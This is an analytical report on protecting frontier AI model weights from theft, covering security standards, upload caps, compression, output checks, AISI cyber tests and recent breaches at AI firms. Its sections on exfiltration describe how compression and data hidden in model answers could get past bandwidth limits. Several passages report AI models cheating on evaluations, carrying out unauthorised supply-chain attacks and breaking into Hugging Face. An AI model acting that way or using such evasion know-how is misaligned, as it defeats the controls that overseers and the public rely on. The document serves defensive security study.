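RAND also gives reasons why its estimates may understate the danger. Most intrusions by states and similarly persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of any publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights is therefore only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

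The scores describe one operation at a time, but a valuable model may attract many. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. If a company's defences stop 95% of standard state operations, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations of this kind succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The scores are also from 2024. AI agents can now break into companies on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. If AI makes zero-days much easier to find, criminals may soon have tools that the experts expected only states to have. Defenders can use the same systems to find and fix flaws first, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

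Better evidence would be difficult to get because a company can't have a hostile intelligence service test its defenses. It can hire experts to imitate a state's hackers, but they have less time, money and legal freedom.

### What SL5 would demand

The most detailed plan for the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from frontier companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Contributors include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of America's National Security Agency (NSA), though they don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

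The task force wants companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

The design centres on "weight enclaves", small, heavily protected areas within a larger network that has no outside connections. An enclave contains the weights and as little software as possible. Researchers have to write their code elsewhere and have it tested and digitally signed before it can run in the enclave. A physical limit on the enclave's connection is meant to stop a thief from sending out the weights even if every other defence fails.

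The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code required them. A skilled spy can extract information from the faint radio signals that computers give off, so metal shielding would block those signals. Visitors would enter through two interlocking doors that let one person in at a time.

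Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. They would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, be interviewed, and be screened again every 13 months. Some restrictions would continue after they left the company.

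A private company may still be unable to vet people well enough, because it lacks a government's legal powers and access to intelligence files. The draft leaves open whether SL5 is achievable without them, and whether any long-distance connection between sites can be secure against a leading state, even with several layers of encryption.

Another unsolved problem is that training data and software from outside the network may contain hidden instructions or patterns designed to make an AI system sabotage research or help steal the weights. The draft requires companies to isolate and screen all such material, but the authors concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They think solving this will take research breakthroughs, so even a company with unlimited money couldn't reach full SL5 just by following the plan.

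If a model is dangerous enough to need SL5, its developer may have to give up many of the benefits of letting people use it, which affects the case for building it. Thiergart and colleagues designed their plan mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research, whose model would be worth more as an internal researcher than as a product. A model on an isolated network can't answer questions from the public in the usual way. In 2024, RAND also judged that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers was not feasible.

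### Keeping the weights inside the hardware

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model is running, when ordinary computers have to decrypt them. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. Before it receives any sensitive data, it can prove to another computer that it is genuine and running approved software.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, though the technology was not ready for full-scale use in 2024. It had improved by 2026, but not enough. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of the protection. Makers of commercial chips don't claim to stop an attacker who physically tampers with the hardware. A thief might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would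 release alone.

A more ambitious proposal is a secure weight module. Banks and internet companies already keep their most important encryption keys in tamper-resistant devices that use a key without releasing it. A weight module would do the same for a model, so users could send questions and receive answers but nobody could take out the weights. Such a device is much harder to build for a model than for a key, because a key is tiny and the calculations that use it are simple.

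For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other organisations what would do most to improve AI security. The group ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a secure weight module eighth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective proposals, probably because new hardware takes a lot of time and money. The first of those six was a public library of security tools and advice.

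Some caution is reasonable because three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from several of the recommendations. The authors disclose this and sent the paper to independent reviewers.

Chip design also limits how quickly companies can act. Suppliers have to design security features into a chip before production starts, so AI companies need to tell them what they want years in advance. A developer that asks for more secure chips only after discovering that its newest model is dangerous will have to wait for a later generation of hardware.

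### What security costs in research speed

The main drawback of strong security is lost time. Restricting access to the weights reduces the number of people who can test ideas on them. Teams that can't discuss their work with one another may spend weeks on a problem that another team has already solved. The ban on writing code interactively inside an enclave would slow down much everyday research, since researchers often learn by changing something and seeing what happens.

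SL5 could also restrict how companies train models. A company may want to spread a large training run over several data centres, which would then have to exchange enormous quantities of data. Under the draft standard, any transfer too large for the enclave's connection would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say that this might make some training across several sites infeasible. One speculative alternative is for the sites to work separately and exchange drives once a day.

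Nobody seems to have measured the total slowdown. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the costs and benefits of the strictest measures. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives a 50% slowdown as an example of what no company could accept while competing. When he wrote the essay in 2025, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival.

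Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its rival and new security measures halve its speed. If the rival continues as before, the lead disappears in six months. If the slowdown is only 10%, the lead lasts two and a half years. A company might accept the smaller slowdown but would be very reluctant to accept the larger one, especially if it believed the rival was less careful. The size of the slowdown therefore matters a great deal, but it is one of the least certain numbers in the debate.

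Brundage worries that researchers annoyed by strict security rules would move to a competitor or another country. He also thinks requiring a government security clearance for everyone at an American frontier company is unworkable, because many essential staff are not US citizens.

Companies can reduce the burden of security by limiting what they protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel to the weights study, examines how to protect the ideas behind a model, such as new training methods. It finds that security and productivity conflict even more for ideas than for weights, because an idea may be in dozens of documents and in the heads of everyone who uses it. Strong protection would involve restricting researchers' travel and conversations. A company could instead protect its weights at SL4 and its ideas at a much lower level.

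That compromise makes sense if the main fear is theft by a terrorist or criminal group, which would find a finished model much more useful than a training method. It is less reassuring if the thief is a state with its own researchers and data centres.

The draft SL5 standard contains a similar compromise. It keeps the strictest rules inside the enclaves and allows faster, less controlled experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, as long as the code runs in a confined environment. A company could also construct the buildings and order the chips now, but delay the most disruptive rules until it had a model that needed them. But it would then have to accept the slowdown when its model was most valuable and the race most intense.

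### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said this was well below what was needed against a highly capable state such as China. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA. She thought the companies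 "could do a lot more" and that someone should require them to.

Anthropic has said much of this itself. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. It said it was investing in stronger protection and didn't believe any leading developer had yet reached the necessary level.

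This admission is probably the best evidence available, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. The remark about other developers is less reliable, because Anthropic doesn't fully know how secure its rivals are and benefits if the public sees the shortfall as an industry-wide problem.

The admission may also help explain why Rosen put the companies below full SL3. RAND designed that level to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, whereas Anthropic decided in May 2025 that its own ASL-3 protections did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. A company can therefore satisfy its own policy and still fall short of RAND's similarly named level.

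The difference between SL3 and SL4 is large. A company at SL3 can probably keep out a criminal gang, which is reassuring if the main fear is direct theft by terrorists or criminals, but it should expect a determined leading state to succeed in stealing a model.

The report came just after American officials disclosed that the two companies had developed software capable of breaking some of the encryption that protects banks, communications and national security information. According to Daily Sabah, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other agencies said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Anyone who stole a model with that ability could use it before the rest of the world had changed its encryption.

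The Financial Times account covers only two companies, but the overall risk of a leak also depends on Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers.

Outsiders can't easily check these companies' claims. Doing so would require a thorough audit by people who could examine a company's systems and publish at least a summary. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked developing protocols for such audits seventh among their most important priorities, which suggests that the existing protocols are inadequate. A company can't publish everything about its defences without helping attackers, but it could let an independent auditor publish its overall level of security.

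Progress also seems slow compared with RAND's recommendations. In 2024 RAND listed urgent measures that frontier companies had not fully put in place, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights and starting programmes against insider threats. It thought companies could complete most of them within about a year if they prioritised them. More than two years later, the reported assessments place two of the leading developers around, but not above, the security level that includes those measures.

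The companies reply that they can't do this alone. Anthropic said in response to the report that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, and that companies and governments needed to keep cooperating. Rosen partly agrees. She thinks the companies will need classified information about threats and specialist help from the US government. The task force and RAND both say much the same about SL5, so the companies' argument has some merit. But it is a poor explanation for falling short of SL3, which a well-run private company can reach.

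### "Not secure now" and "impossible to secure"

Much of the pessimism about securing model weights concerns timing. In 2024, the head of Palisade Research argued that companies were not on track to secure them, and the evidence since then mostly supports that. The claim that nobody could secure them, even with ample money, time and government help, is a stronger one.

Brundage called people who took that further step "security doomers", including those who thought protection was possible but would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He took their reasons seriously: attackers need to succeed only once, AI systems depend on a huge amount of complicated software from outside suppliers, and even Iran's heavily guarded uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was sabotaged. He also accepted that the gradual improvements companies were making would not stop sophisticated states from stealing the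 extremely powerful systems he expected very soon.

He disagrees about what is possible. He wants companies to be able to protect the weights of a few especially dangerous or valuable models, but he doesn't think they can keep all their ideas secret, and he doesn't want them to lock up every model. Weights are well suited to protection because the files are large and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Customers and most of a company's own researchers can use a model by sending it questions.

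In the system he imagines, several people would have to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre. Equipment at both ends of every cable would let through only certain kinds of questions and answers, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual would trigger a review. Guards would watch everyone who came near the chips. Well-funded teams would repeatedly try to break in.

Brundage's main historical example is nuclear weapons. Many people would like to steal one, but governments have protected them well while keeping them ready for use. He also points to the private keys that secure internet commerce. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, but their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them.

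Both comparisons are encouraging, but neither is very close. A country will probably notice that a nuclear weapon is missing, whereas a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. An internet company can keep its most important keys in a vault and use them rarely, but a popular model runs continuously on thousands of chips, and its developer keeps changing it. The comparison with keys is closer for a model that the developer uses only internally, at one or two sites.

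The argument that large models are harder to steal has also become weaker. Brundage assumed in his essay that a thief would have to move several terabytes, but the compression research described earlier suggests that a patient thief could move much less.

His definition of success is also fairly modest. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one. But as training becomes more expensive, thieves can afford to spend more. Thiergart and colleagues expect a state to spend at most $1 billion on a top-priority operation. If a model costs $5 billion to develop, a state that spent $1 billion stealing it would still save $4 billion.

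The case that weights can never be secure is much weaker than the case that they aren't secure today. RAND excluded from its SL5 benchmark any measure that needed novel research or might prove impossible. The remaining measures are expensive and inconvenient, and some need years of engineering, but most extend what governments and companies already do. The biggest doubt is whether they would be enough against the strongest states, and experts disagree about that.

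Brundage also argues persuasively that governments can pay for some of the security research and companies can share the results, because every company gains if somebody develops a secure chip or a well-tested system for letting staff use a model without touching its weights. That would reduce the disadvantage of adopting the measures first. The measures would still slow a company's research, which is why he still expects companies acting alone to do too little.

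Time may be a bigger obstacle than feasibility. RAND estimated in 2024 that the most advanced protections might take about five years, which fits the task force's target of 2028 or 2029. But the models the task force most wants to protect may arrive just as soon. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI may be only one or two years from building its own successors.

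A developer that wanted to wait until such a model could be protected before building it would have to start work on secure buildings, chips and staff vetting well in advance.

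## What controlled tests show about stealing weights and about AI as an attacker

Most of the protections in the SL5 plan take years to build, but developers can already use one, a limit on how much data leaves their servers. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that weights can leave a data centre either physically, for instance on a hard drive, or through the internet connection. If guards and locks prevent physical theft, a thief has to send terabytes through a connection that the developer controls.

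### A cap turns theft into a wait

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that because weights are such large files, a strict enough cap on outgoing data might prevent their theft even if an attacker completely controlled the servers that run the model.

Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the cap on outgoing data is 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who uses the whole allowance needs 200 days to copy the model, compared with a few hours on a fast connection without a cap. If the thief can compress the file to a quarter of its size, the theft takes 50 days, and at a sixteenth it takes 12.5.

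A delay helps only if somebody notices the theft before it ends. If the developer has the same chance *p* of noticing on each day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

| Size of the stolen file | Days needed | Success if p is 0.1% | Success if p is 1% | Success if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 200 | 82% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 500 gigabytes | 50 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
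| 125 gigabytes | 12.5 | 99% | 88% | 53% |

Even a theft that takes 200 days usually succeeds when monitoring is poor, but when monitoring is good, success depends heavily on how much the thief can compress the weights.

A popular service could not operate with such a low cap. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can't set the cap below the amount of data it has to send to its customers. If it sends them a terabyte a day, a thief who could use half of that allowance would have the 2-terabyte model in four days. One commenter on Greenblatt's post acknowledged that the method makes sense only if normal outgoing traffic is roughly the same size as the weights. A company could lower its cap by compressing the text it sends to customers, and it could set a much stricter cap for a model that only its own researchers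 use.

Anthropic adopted bandwidth caps as part of its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected its limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, which implies they weren't yet that low. Like the rest of the ASL-3 security, the caps were aimed at non-state attackers.

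### How far a thief could shrink a model

The sixteenfold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Methods designed for serving models to customers reach about fourfold compression before quality suffers, but a thief can compress further and repair some of the damage later with a little extra training.

The researchers tested this on two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores about 25%. The reductions below assume that each original weight took up 16 bits.

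| Model | Approximate reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | none | 56.5 |
| | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | none | 70.5 |
| | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 11 times | 48.5 |

The paper's claim of sixteenfold compression with little loss rests on the smaller model's score of 54.9, though that model was compressed closer to fourteenfold. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at elevenfold compression. At fivefold, it did no better than with an existing method. But the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison can't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

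The paper's abstract claims that model weights can be compressed by up to 100 times, and the paper suggests that 160 times may be possible for Meta's Llama-3-70B. These figures are based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. The researchers lacked the resources to fully test whether the compressed Llama models still worked.

Even the best-supported result may not carry over to a frontier model. A compressed model can keep its exam score while getting worse at harder tasks, such as carrying out a long cyberattack. Some developers also already store their weights compactly. Kimi K3 uses about four and a half bits per weight, so compressing it to the density of the fourteenfold result would shrink it only by a factor of four.

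The researchers also estimated how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion weights, their assumption for GPT-4, from a service running it. Under the assumptions most favourable to the thief, the theft would take about 16 years if the service sends out only text, or about six months if the thief compresses the weights 32-fold, a level the researchers call extreme. If each user also receives one image a day, the estimates fall to about four months without compression and less than four days with it. The type of output a service sends can therefore matter as much as how well the thief compresses the weights.

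All these estimates assume the attacker has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights. They leave out how the attacker got in, employees who could walk out with a drive, and security built into the hardware. They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, however active the thief is. But a thief who moved more data would probably attract more attention, and compressing the weights on the victim's own machines might too.

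The paper's defences were weaker than its attack. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. A hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made worked better. The mark survived a short period of further training, but the researchers did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. It could help investigators trace a leak, though the weights would already have been stolen.

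### Checking a model's answers

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied a defence for the same situation, having the developer check a random sample of the model's answers. They asked how much data an attacker who controlled the server could still smuggle out among ordinary answers.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. If the developer records the seed, a second computer can check an answer by running the same model on the same question, which should produce almost the same text. Because of small rounding differences, about 2% of tokens in the experiments could come out in more than one way. A thief who changed the answers to carry stolen data would have to stay within that variation or risk detection.

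The researchers ran 500 real chat prompts through four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the attacker could otherwise have sent, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of honest tokens. A theft would then take at least 200 times as long. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

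Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information any attacker could hide in answers that pass the check, so they didn't have to guess which method a thief would use. This makes the result stronger than a test showing that the check caught a few particular attacks. They acknowledge that a clever attacker might find unusual prompts that leave more room for variation than the ones they tried.

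The calculation also assumes that the stolen data can't be compressed further. If a thief could first compress the model sixteenfold, the 200 days would fall back to 12.5.

The defence also works only if the attacker can't control the computer that does the checking, tamper with the logs, or predict which answers the developer will check. If the attacker has already taken over the computer that serves customers, protecting the checking computer may be difficult, although the checking computer can be slower and much more isolated because customers don't depend on it. The study leaves out physical theft and side channels (indirect signals such as the timing of a computer's operations).

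False alarms could be a practical problem. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of honest tokens, it would raise 10,000 false alarms for every million of them. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to the company's security team to decide how many alarms from one account or machine justify an investigation. They also say the scheme can't protect weights by itself.

They regard a leak that takes months or years as much less serious, because the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. This reasoning holds for commercial value, but an outdated model could still help someone make a biological weapon.

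### An AI system against a simulated company

Both papers start from the point where an attacker has already broken in. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied whether AI systems can carry out the earlier stages of an attack. It built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

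AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete cyber tasks meant for beginners.

The following month, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step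 attack on an industrial control system.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65% with three successes and about 26 to 88% with six. The newer version may well be better, but the difference could also be luck.

The trend is clearer in AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the collection can no longer measure the best models well. If task length kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in two years. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, but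 a developer planning security for 2028 can't safely assume that attackers will still be limited to the tools of 2026.

As of late October 2026, AISI had announced no newer result for the 32-step network on its blog. It had published other kinds of test, including simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Those simulations give evidence of what a model is inclined to do, whereas the 32-step test shows what it can do when instructed. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a success rate may partly reflect skill at getting around the test.

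### What the simulated network lacks

Nobody defends the simulated network, which is its biggest difference from a real company's. It has no security team watching for intruders and none of the usual defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also gave the models their first foothold inside the network and told them to attack. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

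The missing penalty makes it hard to apply the success rates to real attacks. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, the first failure might alert the company, which could then shut the attacker out. But if nobody notices, the attacker may get all five attempts.

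The tests may also underestimate the models. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving when the models reached that limit. A well-funded attacker could use more tokens and have human experts help when the model got stuck. Real defences also sometimes fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

An AI company's most important servers should be much harder to attack than AISI's simulated network. A thief who took them over would still face the cap on outgoing data and any checks on the model's answers. No published test seems to put all these obstacles in front of an AI attacker at once.

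### Whether AI helps defenders more

Defenders can use the same systems. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models. The institute has also used frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes.

A frontier developer has some advantages as a defender. It can use its newest model before anyone else does, give that model the company's source code, and fix the flaws the model finds before an attacker sees the system. It can also redesign its network, which an intruder can't do. But someone still has to write and install a repair for each flaw without breaking anything else.

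The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argued in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the July incident was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to AI models makes software harder to secure.

None of AISI's published results measures whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. A model that scores high at finding flaws could help either side, and the simulated attacks had no defenders. To measure the balance, researchers would have to give both sides the same models and see whether attackers succeeded more or less often than before. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its simulations. That would show how well AI attackers cope with resistance, but it would measure the balance only if the defenders also had AI.

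The answer may differ between the company that builds a model and the people a leak would endanger. A well-funded developer might use AI to protect its weights, while a hospital with old software and a small technical staff falls further behind. If the weights leaked anyway, the hospital would face attackers using the model without its safeguards. Better cyber defence also would not protect the public from a pathogen that a leaked model had helped someone make.

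### From the laboratory to a real company

Laboratory tests show that a developer can no longer assume that its weights are safe because they are large, or that an AI system will lose track of its task halfway through a long attack. But the tests can't establish how likely a particular company is to lose its weights over a particular period, and the argument against building such models depends on that probability.

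To steal weights over a network, an attacker has to get in, reach the weights and send them out before anyone stops the transfer. AISI's simulations cover something like the first two stages on an easy target, and the two papers cover the last. Multiplying their results would not give a real company's risk, because each comes from different conditions and how an attacker gets through one stage affects the next. An attacker who draws attention while getting in, for example, will have less time to send the weights out.

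The two papers also cover only theft over a network. A 200-day wait gives little protection if a bribed technician can carry the weights out on a hard drive.

A developer could learn more by testing its own systems. It could store a dummy file as large as its real weights under the same protection and hire outsiders to steal it, without warning the staff who monitor the network. It could then compare how long it takes to notice the theft with how many days its cap is supposed to delay one.

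## Breaches, spies and accidents at AI companies

If any company has run such a test, it doesn't seem to have published the results, so outsiders have to judge from past incidents. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nobody seems to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model since then. But in 2026, outsiders broke into OpenAI and Anthropic, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI technology, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder.

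AI companies have lost many other secrets, which people who expect weights to leak can cite as evidence. Those who think companies can protect weights can reply that thieves still haven't got them, even though they are the most valuable secret. Judging between these readings requires knowing what each intruder was after and how close they came to the weights.

### LLaMA leaked without a break-in

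In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. It gave the model files to researchers who applied for them and accepted its terms. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but by then people were running and modifying the models on their own computers. Later that year, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

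Meta had handed out the copies itself, so this doesn't count as a theft. Sharing a file so widely makes a leak likely even if almost everyone is honest. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of passing the file on, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The LLaMA leak caused no catastrophe, but the model was too weak to cause one. The case is good evidence that a company shouldn't give out copies of a model it wants to keep private. It is much weaker evidence about the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because customers use those models without receiving a copy.

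### Unfinished models at Fireworks

The closest thing to a confirmed theft since December 2025 happened at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. Intruders got in twice in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the first group used Fireworks' internal credentials to enter customer accounts. The company later confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The second intrusion came through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' machines. It involved tens of thousands of files, according to a person familiar with the matter.

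Fireworks doesn't appear to have said whose models these were, or whether the intruders copied them. If the intruders did, weights leaked, but nothing suggests that any belonged to a frontier model. Greig reports that Notion, one of the affected customers, had used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which anyone could have downloaded legally. The theft of a privately trained model would harm the customer who trained it, but probably wouldn't endanger the public.

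Greig also reports that investigators blamed the first intrusion on a well-known criminal group seeking money. So criminals with no known help from a state reached a place where a company kept other people's unfinished models. If a frontier developer stored its weights with a host that had similar weaknesses, criminals might reach them without breaking into the developer's own network.

### Two engineers

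Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for its supercomputing data centres. According to TechSpot's *Former Google engineer indicted for allegedly stealing AI secrets*, prosecutors said that between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account. He pasted the contents into a note-taking app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which got them past Google's systems for detecting data leaks.

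The files mostly described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. Neither TechSpot nor ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* mentions model weights. At the time, Ding was secretly working for two Chinese AI start-ups, one of which he had founded. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI secrets for China, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

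Ding could not have stolen weights in the same way, because nobody can paste terabytes of numbers into a note-taking app. The slow detection in his case is more worrying. ABC News reports that Google confronted him about some of his uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after prosecutors said the copying began. By then he had travelled to China to pitch his company to investors. After Google questioned him, a colleague scanned his badge to make it look as if he was at the office. A cap on outgoing data would probably not have caught him, since documents are tiny compared with a model.

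The second engineer has not been convicted of anything. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Company leaders used the room for meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Investigators think someone put the recorder there about two days earlier.

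Federal agents arrested a 35-year-old OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October over an alleged attempt to record confidential meetings. Prosecutors say that he was not authorised to enter the room involved, that he used an AI chatbot to learn how to build and hide the recording device, and that security staff found a second recorder in his bag. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that he is charged with using, or trying to use, an electronic device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

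Reuters reports that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. But the authorities have not publicly established that any government directed him or received a recording, and his lawyer denies that foreign spying was involved.

OpenAI said it had "no indication" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder can't capture weights, but it might capture a conversation about where the company keeps them and who can reach them, which would help someone planning a theft. If the allegations are true, a well-paid engineer at a frontier company was willing to risk prison for its secrets.

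### Three break-ins by outsiders

In 2023, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its newest model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. The public learned of the breach from press reports in July 2024.

The July 2026 break-in at OpenAI went further. Three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security firm, were looking for flaws to report to the companies concerned. They started with Discourse, the outside service that hosts OpenAI's public forum. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes the attack step by step.

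On 23 July the researchers found a bug in how Discourse processed certain images. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, in a version Anthropic offers to vetted security specialists, to write code to exploit it, but Claude failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had a working attack. This let the researchers into the forum's server, where they found login tokens, strings of characters that prove a user's identity to a website. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees.

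The researchers could use an employee's ChatGPT account to read files in OpenAI's main code store, which staff call the monorepo, and to suggest changes to it. To prove they had access, they proposed one harmless edit that would have added their firm's name to a documentation file. Nobody at OpenAI accepted it. The researchers say they stopped once they realised they could see sensitive data, and OpenAI's own review found only "limited reads" of private material. People familiar with the monorepo said it holds the company's algorithmic secrets but is not thought to contain model weights.

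The attack took less than 72 hours and less than $3,000 of AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). OpenAI paid the researchers a $6,500 reward. The bug was a zero-day, the kind of flaw that a company at SL3 is supposed to withstand. Criminals may not need much money to mount an attack like Hacktron's. The security company ThreatDown found people selling illicit access to the same kind of specialist AI account for as little as $800.

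In October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems hacked Anthropic. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the start-up's researchers had tried for a few days without success. They then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including some about Anthropic's most advanced models.

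Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Infobae argues that detecting Cathedral did not amount to stopping it, since it had already read a good deal.

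Both companies have a commercial interest in how the story is told. Cathedral sells AI security to the US government and to businesses, so a frightening report is good advertising. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and not disclosing everything it had done. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

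Both attacks in 2026 started in software the victim had bought from a supplier. Infobae notes that thousands of companies use the same kinds of sales and personnel tools as Anthropic. A hostile group with Cathedral's methods could therefore have entered several AI developers through one supplier.

### Files that Anthropic published by mistake

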